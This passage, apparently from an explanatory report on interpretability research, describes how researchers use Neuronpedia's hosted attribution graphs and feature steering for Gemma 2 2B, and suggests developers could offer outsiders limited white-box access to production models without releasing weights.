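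Researchers without powerful hardware can use hosted models. Neuronpedia generates graphs on request and lets users steer features in Gemma 2 2B through a web page. Birardi and Paulo obtained their graphs through Neuronpedia's API. Generating and labelling the graph for one prompt took them 14 to 24 minutes with a single mid-range GPU.

A developer could offer outsiders something similar for a production model, a limited form of de facto white-box access, by computing graphs and running interventions for prompts they choose without releasing the weights. The planning study used Qwen3 models, whose weights anyone can download, even though Hanna worked on it through Anthropic's fellowship programme and with an Anthropic co-author.
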